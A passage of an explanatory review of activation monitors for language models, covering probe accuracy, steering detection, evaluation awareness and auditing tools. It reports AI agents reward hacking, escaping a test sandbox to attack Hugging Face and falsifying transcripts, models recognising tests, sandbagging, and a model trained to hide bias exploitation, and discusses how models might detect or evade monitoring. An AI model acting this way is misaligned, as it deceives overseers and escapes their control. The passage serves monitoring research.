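| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The harmless short prompts in the table were all coding requests. The selected probe raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless questions about security, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14.1%. But the probe missed 26% of conversations that became malicious only after several turns, about twice as many as Flash. None of the changes did much against users who deliberately adapt their requests to get past a monitor.

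### Combining a probe with a larger model

A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify every request. To compare accuracy, they combined the error rates into one figure, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The selected probe did slightly worse on this test, with a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

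A cascade combines the probe with the language model. The probe clears any request that scores below a lower threshold, flags any that scores above an upper one, and passes the rest to the language model. When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade's weighted error was lower than that of either classifier alone, although the margins of error are wide and overlap.

### How many alarms are right

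Because harmful requests are rare, even a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful requests, and 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful:

genuine alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are right: 90 / 1,090 ≈ 0.083

So the monitor raises about 1,090 alarms, and about one in twelve is correct. The rates used in this calculation are almost exactly those that AlphaEvolve's probe achieved on short prompts. The selected probe, with its false positive rate of 0.7%, would raise about 7,000 false alarms, and only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Both probes would do worse on real traffic, because it includes harmless questions about security. AlphaEvolve's probe flagged 5.4% of those, so if they made up 1% of the million requests, they would add more than 500 false alarms.

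A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If another classifier looked only at the 1,090 alarms, kept 90% of the genuine ones and rejected 95% of the false ones, 81 genuine and 50 false alarms would remain, so 62% would be genuine. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless question that sounds like an attack may well trigger both.

The first monitor in this example also misses ten harmful requests a day, and the second check misses another nine, even when nobody tries to evade them.

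### Cases missing from the training data

Long inputs are one example of distribution shift. Another occurs when the training data cover only some forms of what a monitor looks for. Developers seldom have enough real examples of harmful or deceptive conversations, so they often ask a language model to write some. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many of these synthetic examples a probe needs for three tasks: recognising high-stakes situations, recognising replies that could injure someone, and recognising whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

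With 80 examples, probes for the first two tasks came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC. Probes for instruction-following needed several times as many, and their AUROC was up to 0.21 lower with 80 examples than with 590. But no single kind of case, such as an unjustified refusal or a reply that contradicts a supplied document, was especially hard to learn. Roughly ten examples of each kind were enough for half of the probe's eventual improvement. The tasks differed in how well training on one kind of case carried over to the others. On real conversations, a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation typically scored an AUROC of 0.87 on the other kinds, compared with 0.59 for instruction-following, which is not far above chance.

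A developer therefore gains little from adding thousands of similar examples if the training data lacks a whole kind of example. All three kinds of probe reached an AUROC of about 0.98 when they were trained on the same kind of data as the test, so the activations contained the information. Checkervarty did not test deception, but deception also takes many forms, and a probe trained on one form might miss another because its training data contained nothing like it, which would look the same as successful concealment.

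### Rounding errors

Even the same prompt doesn't always produce the same activations. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When a language model runs on a server, the order of many additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the hardware processes together. To repeat a forward pass exactly, a developer has to keep such settings fixed.

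*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measures how often a probe's verdicts change when the batch size or number format changes. Khatri trained 768 probes on three small models to recognise spam or the tone of a film review, then ran each probe with other settings. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of the verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size varied, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

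While the models were generating text, 2.8% of the verdicts changed, mostly because the text had changed. A small rounding difference can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens a model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on that token. With a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made a quarter of the pairs of runs diverge by the twentieth token. The verdicts differed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, and in at most 0.15% where the tokens matched.

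If an inspector compares a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real use, and the two run on different server settings, a few per cent of the verdicts on generated text may differ even though the model has not recognised that it is being tested. Khatri found that the change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because verdicts that became wrong were offset by others that became right. The affected cases lay very close to the probe's threshold, so a probe for a subtler property, with more borderline cases, would probably change its verdict more often.

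### When the developer updates the model

A probe's weights apply to particular positions in one model's activation vectors. Further training can change what those positions represent, and a new model may have vectors of a different length, so the old probe won't run on it. Antivirus companies have to update their signatures because malware authors change their programs, whereas an activation monitor may need updating because the developer updated the model.

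Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the raw positions. They choose several hundred reference texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how its activations compare with those of every anchor. The measure is the angle between two activation vectors u and v:

angle = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

where |u| is the length of u. For u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), the angle is 45 degrees. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, and a probe that has learned from such lists can run on another model. The new model has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label any new examples.

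On average, a probe moved to another model in this way kept at least 85% of its AUROC above chance. At 85%, an AUROC of 0.95 would fall to about 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.45 ≈ 0.88. On one collection of safe and unsafe replies, ordinary probes scored 0.965 on the model they came from. Anchored probes scored 0.949 on their own model and 0.864 on a different one, even though the researchers chose the source probe that transferred best. Anchored probes also lost less accuracy than ordinary ones when a model was updated.

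The method sometimes failed even though a new probe could easily detect the property in the target model. A monitor that stops flagging a behaviour after an update may therefore be failing to detect a behaviour that is still present and detectable. The developer can check by rerunning the monitor on labelled examples after each update, but this is much of the work the method was meant to save.

### What a monitor gains from the original run

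People monitor activations partly because they hope to find information that isn't in the text, such as the reason for a decision. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a monitor's accuracy depends on access to the run that produced the behaviour.

In one of their tasks, a model read a personal story, judged whether the writer was in the wrong, and saw a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the model's answer. In the other task, an AI agent decided whether to accept a proposed software change that contained a planted instruction to accept it. The researchers knew the right answers because they had also run every case without the hint or the instruction. Their monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights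 that became active after the conversation ended and could use everything the model had stored while processing it.

For comparison, they trained other monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. One version reworded the text, another kept the words but put the whole conversation into a single message, and a third added an introduction telling the model it was looking at a replay. These changes altered the model's activations, but each monitor still had to predict what had happened in the original run.

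Across four models, monitors with access to the original run reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Those that read repackaged or replayed conversations reached 0.95 to 0.97, and those that read reworded ones reached 0.87 to 0.91. Monitors with access to the original run consistently did better, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternative. This means they correctly ordered at most 14 more of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case.

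Most of the monitors' success therefore didn't depend on the particular computation that produced the answer. The monitors may largely have learned which situations tend to sway the model, and the model's activations reveal the situation whenever it reads the text. Such a monitor would be useful, but its score might stay the same if the model began to behave differently in a familiar situation. Oldfield and colleagues found a clearer benefit from the original run when rewording the prompt changed the model's answer. In those cases, the situation is a poor predictor of the answer.

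The models in this study gave single-token answers, with their written reasoning turned off. The benefit could be larger in long tasks, where a model makes many decisions that its final answer doesn't show. The comparison monitors used the same model's activations, so the result doesn't mean a separate program reading the text would do as well.

### Reward hacking

Developers most want help with long tasks. AI agents often engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from a company that sells tools for inspecting models, tested Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common benchmarks for agents. It reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the test. Its broad definition includes reproducing a solution from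 memory after being told to work it out. Even at a rate of 50%, a monitor that catches 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs is right in about 95% of its alarms.

Goodfire's researchers found a direction in a model's activations by subtracting averages over simple examples of computer code. To learn what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. These included one about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and another about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. This is good evidence that the direction is related to cheating, but it also means that text about cheating activates it, so a probe built on it might flag a model that is honestly discussing the subject.

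According to Goodfire, its probes work well beyond the data they were trained on and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss. A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* concludes that activations alone are not enough to prevent reward hacking. It describes agents in a text-based game and a simulated online shop, both with scoring rules that an agent could exploit. Models with a trained tendency to reward hack did so especially when their surroundings offered a shortcut.

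### The July 2026 incident

Goodfire's main example of reward hacking is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol found a way out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of that nonprofit evaluator and one of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how to fool the test's automatic scorer.

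The published investigations appear not to have used activations. OpenAI describes reviewing the chains of thought, actions and final outputs of millions of runs. METR worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. METR couldn't recompute the activations because OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

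OpenAI plans to prevent another such incident through tighter isolation, more security monitoring and much wider use of chain-of-thought monitors. The plan doesn't mention activation monitors. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, but their openness also makes the incident a poor test of whether activations would have revealed more.

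OpenAI got an early warning on 27 June, when a conventional security tool detected agents scanning the company's internal network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test, saw that the agents were using a software store as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run.

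## Can a model notice that its activations are being read or changed?

Evasive malware usually checks for a debugger first. Whether a language model could make a similar check depends on whether the inspector only reads its activations or also changes them.

### Copying activations and editing them

A probe copies the activation vector h, computes w·h + b from the copy, and leaves h as it was. Steering replaces h with

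h′ = h + αv

where v is a vector associated with some concept and α sets the strength. Take the vector from the earlier probe example, h = (0.8, −0.2, 1.5). The probe gives it a score of 0.65, and the next layer still receives (0.8, −0.2, 1.5). Steering with α = 2 and v = (0.5, 0, −0.5) produces h′ = (1.8, −0.2, 0.5). If the next layer subtracts the third number from the first, its result changes from −0.7 to 1.3, and the change carries through to later layers.

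A probe therefore resembles an observer outside the guest system, and steering resembles a debugger that edits a program's memory. In one respect, a probe is better hidden than outside observers of malware such as Ether, because it can be fully transparent. A model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers used to pick each token. If a probe changes none of these, every possible output is exactly as likely with the probe as without it. The model's answers to any question would then distinguish monitored from unmonitored runs no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

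This argument covers only the probe's arithmetic. Saving activations may require different server settings, which can cause small rounding differences. A monitor's alarm may also lead to a blocked request or a warning, which the model then receives as text. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) found that some models, in rare cases, inferred that a monitor was reading their written reasoning. An October 2026 social-media post claims that a model learned in training to tell when its activations are being read, but no supporting written report seems to be available.

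Even without detecting a monitor, a model could also assume that someone is reading its activations, because its training data may describe activation monitors. But it would make the same assumption in every conversation. Malware that treated every computer as a sandbox would never attack, and a developer would have little reason to worry about a model that always behaved as if it were monitored.

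### Reading the text afterwards

Anyone who has the weights and the saved text can pass the same tokens through the model after the original run and record the activations. Without steering, these match the original activations, apart from rounding. A malware analyst who repeats a run has to let the program act again, and it may act differently. The saved text, by contrast, can't change, and the second pass doesn't need to generate any new text, so the model has no opportunity to respond.

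A probe can also read the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a way to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements in an answer that the supplied documents don't support. A second model, the observer, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer as plain text. It does this in one forward pass, without generating any text, and a probe reads its activations. The method works even if the company that owns the first model gives outsiders no access to that model's activations.

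Reading activations afterwards is too late to stop a harmful action, but it can help an investigator find out what happened. It also seems to lose little accuracy, since the monitors that Oldfield and colleagues trained on replayed conversations did almost as well as those with access to the original run. But if someone steered the original run, replaying the text without the steering vector produces different activations.

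### Timing checks without a clock

Malware's timing checks compare two clock readings, but a forward pass contains no clock, and its result doesn't depend on how long the computation takes. If an inspector paused the computation between two layers and studied the activations for an hour, the next layer would receive the same numbers as it would without the pause. The model also receives no information about how long the previous token took.

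An agent with tools may be able to tell the time by running a command that prints it, reading timestamps in a log or checking a website. Each reading becomes part of the text that the model processes. If a larger model takes 20 seconds to approve each command before it runs, a command that normally takes one second will finish after 21, and the agent's log will show the delay.

An agent can't identify the cause of a delay from the delay alone, because a busy server or a slow network could have the same effect. A malware author can set a threshold by timing unobserved runs, but an agent may never have worked without the approval step, so it may have no baseline. A probe needs so little computation that its delay would probably be undetectable among ordinary variations in server and network speed.

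Developers can avoid the problem by checking saved activations later, or by letting the agent continue while the check runs. They could also falsify the times that the agent's tools report, although a clock on an outside website would be as hard to falsify here as in a malware sandbox.

### Concept injection

Steering changes what later layers receive, so they can respond to it. Anthropic tested whether its Claude models would report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for many other words to get a vector for the concept of bread. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector in some trials and nothing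 in others.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. The production models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

Two later studies repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B, including the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant. In another version, the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, because assistants often learn to deny having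 thoughts.

| Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B | 4% to 54%, depending on the layer | 1% to 14% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4% to 32%, depending on the layer | 1% to 13% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
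| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | not given | 42.3% |

The base model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one, so its reports didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had high false positive rates.

The zeros in the last column do not rule out false positives. With none in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with none in 30, about 10%. If developers steered one conversation in a thousand, and a model reported steering in 20% of those conversations and 1% of the others, then in a million conversations it would make 200 correct reports and 9,990 false ones. Only about 2% of its reports would be correct. If the model changed its behaviour whenever it seemed to detect steering,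 it would mostly do so in conversations that nobody had steered.

The prompt also helped the models a great deal by telling them what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection. An inspector who steers a model in secret would not ask it that question.

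*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) found an even stronger effect of the prompt in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept into the earlier part of a conversation and asked about it later. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how AI introspection might work raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A related post, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reports similar effects from vague and poetic prompts about resonance and echoes, so the information didn't have to be accurate. A model's denial under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it would fail to detect steering under another.

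### Other explanations for a yes

An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original question about injection. At one layer and strength, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injections in its own activations more often than either, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result at that layer and strength. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

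*Introspection or entropy?* examines whether a model's "yes" answer reflects its internal state or only a disturbance of its output. It concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

The models were also much worse at naming the injected concept than at reporting an injection. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Steering towards bread also makes a model more likely to write about bread, which can produce a correct guess without the model detecting the concept. When the researchers stopped steering before the model answered, it named the concept far less often.

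Even if a model can detect something unusual, it may not be able to tell whether its activations were changed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they manipulated the text of the prompt instead of the activations. Three open models could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart, so they may have been reacting to any irregularity, including an odd prompt.

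For an inspector, whether a model behaves differently when its activations are read or changed matters more than whether noticing this counts as introspection. Malware can exit when a debugger is present without understanding what a debugger is. But malware that also exited whenever a user did something odd would rarely reach its victims. Similarly, a model that couldn't distinguish steering from a strange prompt could react to the prompt as if it were being steered.

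Steering can make a model's account of its own behaviour less accurate. Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the word's vector into the activations before the forced answer, Claude more often said that it had chosen the word, sometimes inventing a reason. Similarly, an analyst can hide a debugger from malware by resetting the field that the malware checks.

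### Models that report nothing

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to detect changes to their own activations. Ferrara compared the models' reports on altered runs with three controls. In sham runs nothing changed, which exposes a model that always reports a change. Other runs received a random change intended to disrupt the output about as much as the real one, which tested whether the model detected only general disruption. In the third control, a copy of the model saw only the visible text, because a report shows access to internal states only if it contains more than an outside reader could infer.

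The main analysis covered 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. The models' reports distinguished altered runs from sham runs at almost exactly chance level (AUROC about 0.5007), but in two of the models, probes on the same activations detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an intervention (AUROC 0.647).

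In a later experiment, reported in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction to three models' activations while they carried out neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The direction separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials. Even when the direction stayed active during the question and the answer, at the strength used in earlier work, pain was named in at most 1.9% of trials.

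The pain direction did affect the model's behavior. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. A probe could distinguish the two directions almost perfectly. For these models, an inspector would learn much more about the change by using a probe than by asking the model.

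Several differences could explain why Ferrara found so little compared with the concept-injection studies. Ferrara used smaller models, asked most of the questions after the steering had stopped, and steered along different directions. The concept-injection studies also reported results for the layers and strengths that worked best, and Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their detection rates.

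*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews the first year of this research and repeats the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other explanations can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can inspect, so Shiller argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different.

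### Training a model to detect steering

Training can improve a model's ability to detect changes to its activations, which is otherwise weak. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models on 500 concepts to report whether someone had injected a vector into their activations and what it represented. They included trials with no vector, with random noise, and with a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. No trained model reported an injection in the trials without one.

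They also explain why such training should work. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, and steering is easier to detect when it moves them further than they normally vary. In a simplified model, the strength of the signal relative to this variation is

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ records how much the activations vary in each direction and how their variations are related. For a single number, this is the size of the shift divided by its usual spread. A shift of 2 in a number with a usual spread of 0.5 gives a ratio of 4, while the same shift in a number with a spread of 4 gives only 0.5. The trained Gemma 2 9B fitted this pattern, detecting almost nothing at strengths below 1 and more than 90% at a strength of 2. An inspector can therefore make steering harder to detect by using less of it, but the steering may then have too little effect to be useful.

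The trained detector's success also depended on which method researchers used to compute a concept's vector. Gemma detected at least 64% of injections when the vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training, and between 1% and 9% when they didn't, even though all the vectors were the same length. This resembles malware that checks for a particular debugger by name, where an analyst can avoid detection by using another tool. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman also found narrow learning in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained a small model to detect concept vectors with 100% accuracy, but training it only on detection did little to help it name the concepts.

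Training for detection made the models worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Shrinking the change made by training by a tenth recovered some of the loss without reducing detection. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Malware that detects a debugger can exit, but models trained to report steering did not resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. The trained versions gave the intended wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points, partly because strong steering often made the originals too incoherent to give a usable answer, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. The training also weakened other safeguards. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with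 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training.

The researchers had trained the models only to report steering, so a model also trained to resist it might do better. Safety tests that use steering usually assume that the model can't detect it. That assumption looks reasonable for small open models without special training, but a developer would need to test it for a larger model or one trained by someone else.

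## Can a model tell a test from real use, and do its activations show it?

Malware can recognise a sandbox from its unusual hardware or lack of a user, without finding any analysis tool. The equivalent in a language model is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. A chatbot has only text to go on, but the text can reveal a test if it contains things that are rare in real use, such as multiple-choice questions with four lettered options or evidence of an engineer's affair left where an AI agent will find it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways a model might exploit this ability. It could do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is.

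### What models write about being tested

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model writes, in its answer or chain of thought, that it is probably being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls first seeing Claude Sonnet 3.7 do this spontaneously, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and reports a later rate of 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

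Developers now discuss the problem in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites examples from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess an Anthropic model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator didn't trust the results. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model.

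OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour.

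A model that recognises a test can also use that knowledge to get a better score. The BrowseComp benchmark tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Counting a model's statements that it is being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, describes Claude Mythos behaving as if it had recognised a test, with no sign of this in its chain of thought. Researchers have to look at the activations to find such cases.

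### Turning activations into text and back

A probe tests for one property that somebody chose in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, built at Anthropic, that describes an activation vector in ordinary English without anyone choosing what to look for. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes one activation vector in place of a token and writes a short description of it. The activation reconstructor tries to compute the original vector from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will be poor.

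Let h be the original vector, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average of all the activations. The score is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average vector, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance between the original vectors and h̄ is 0.5, and the average squared distance between the originals and their reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

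An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because the model it was copied from never received an activation in place of a token. To provide starting examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and summarized what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer and reconstructor then trained on these summaries and the matching activations, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer wrote its own descriptions. Training made it more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions, while adjusting the reconstructor to bring its vectors closer to the original activations.

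This score doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two parts could develop a private code that only looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false statements, such as names or quotations that aren't in the text the model was reading. They are more reliable about general themes, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. They had no such check for claims that the model suspected a test.

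### How often Claude Opus 4.6 registered a test

Anthropic used the tool while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One simulation tests whether the model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

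To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. Another language model judged whether each description referred to a test. One such description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

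Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the rates for two of the tests and for real conversations. The figure for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes from the full paper.

| What Opus 4.6 was doing | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A safety test for destructive actions, such as deleting important files | 16% |
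| Real coding work inside Anthropic, with Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who allowed training on their data | under 1% |

In the safety test for destructive actions, Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. The tool flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Only in the blackmail simulation did the model mention being tested in more than 5% of transcripts.

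Comparing 26% with under 1% probably exaggerates the tool's ability to tell tests from real use, because a coding benchmark differs from ordinary conversation in many other ways. Claude Code is a closer comparison for SWE-bench, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were about designing evaluations. The tool reacted to their subject, which is the same kind of mistake as treating a program as malware because it counts processors.

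The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose that one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, and that these mistakes are independent. The share of transcripts flagged by mistake would then be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%, and with 100 tokens it would be nearly 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly recommend using the rates only to compare one set of transcripts with another. A rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model recognised a test 26% of the time.

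The tool can also miss recognition that a model states openly. In the blackmail simulation, Opus 4.6 openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the tool flagged. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 tokens usually missed the sentence that mentioned the test. But even the tokens next to that sentence produced descriptions with no sign of awareness, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

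Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that should make it more or less likely to think so. They steered Opus 4.6 with a vector computed from prompts that announced a test and matching prompts that didn't. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the prompts that announced a test raised the share of flagged transcripts, and steering away from them lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

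Another experiment suggests that the model uses some of the information in the descriptions. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced the reward with a penalty in the verbalizer's descriptions, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

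### Finding a hidden motive

The same researchers tested whether the tool helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a specific motive. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting the biases.

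Without access to the model's training data, an auditor with the autoencoder succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. An auditor without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found a description that mentioned known biases in reward models. The autoencoder had never trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of a model that had been trained on them.

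Even with the tool, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model referred to particular biases but never to reward models. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The tool is therefore most useful to an auditor who can't search the training data or doesn't know which part to search.

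### A probe for tests in six open models

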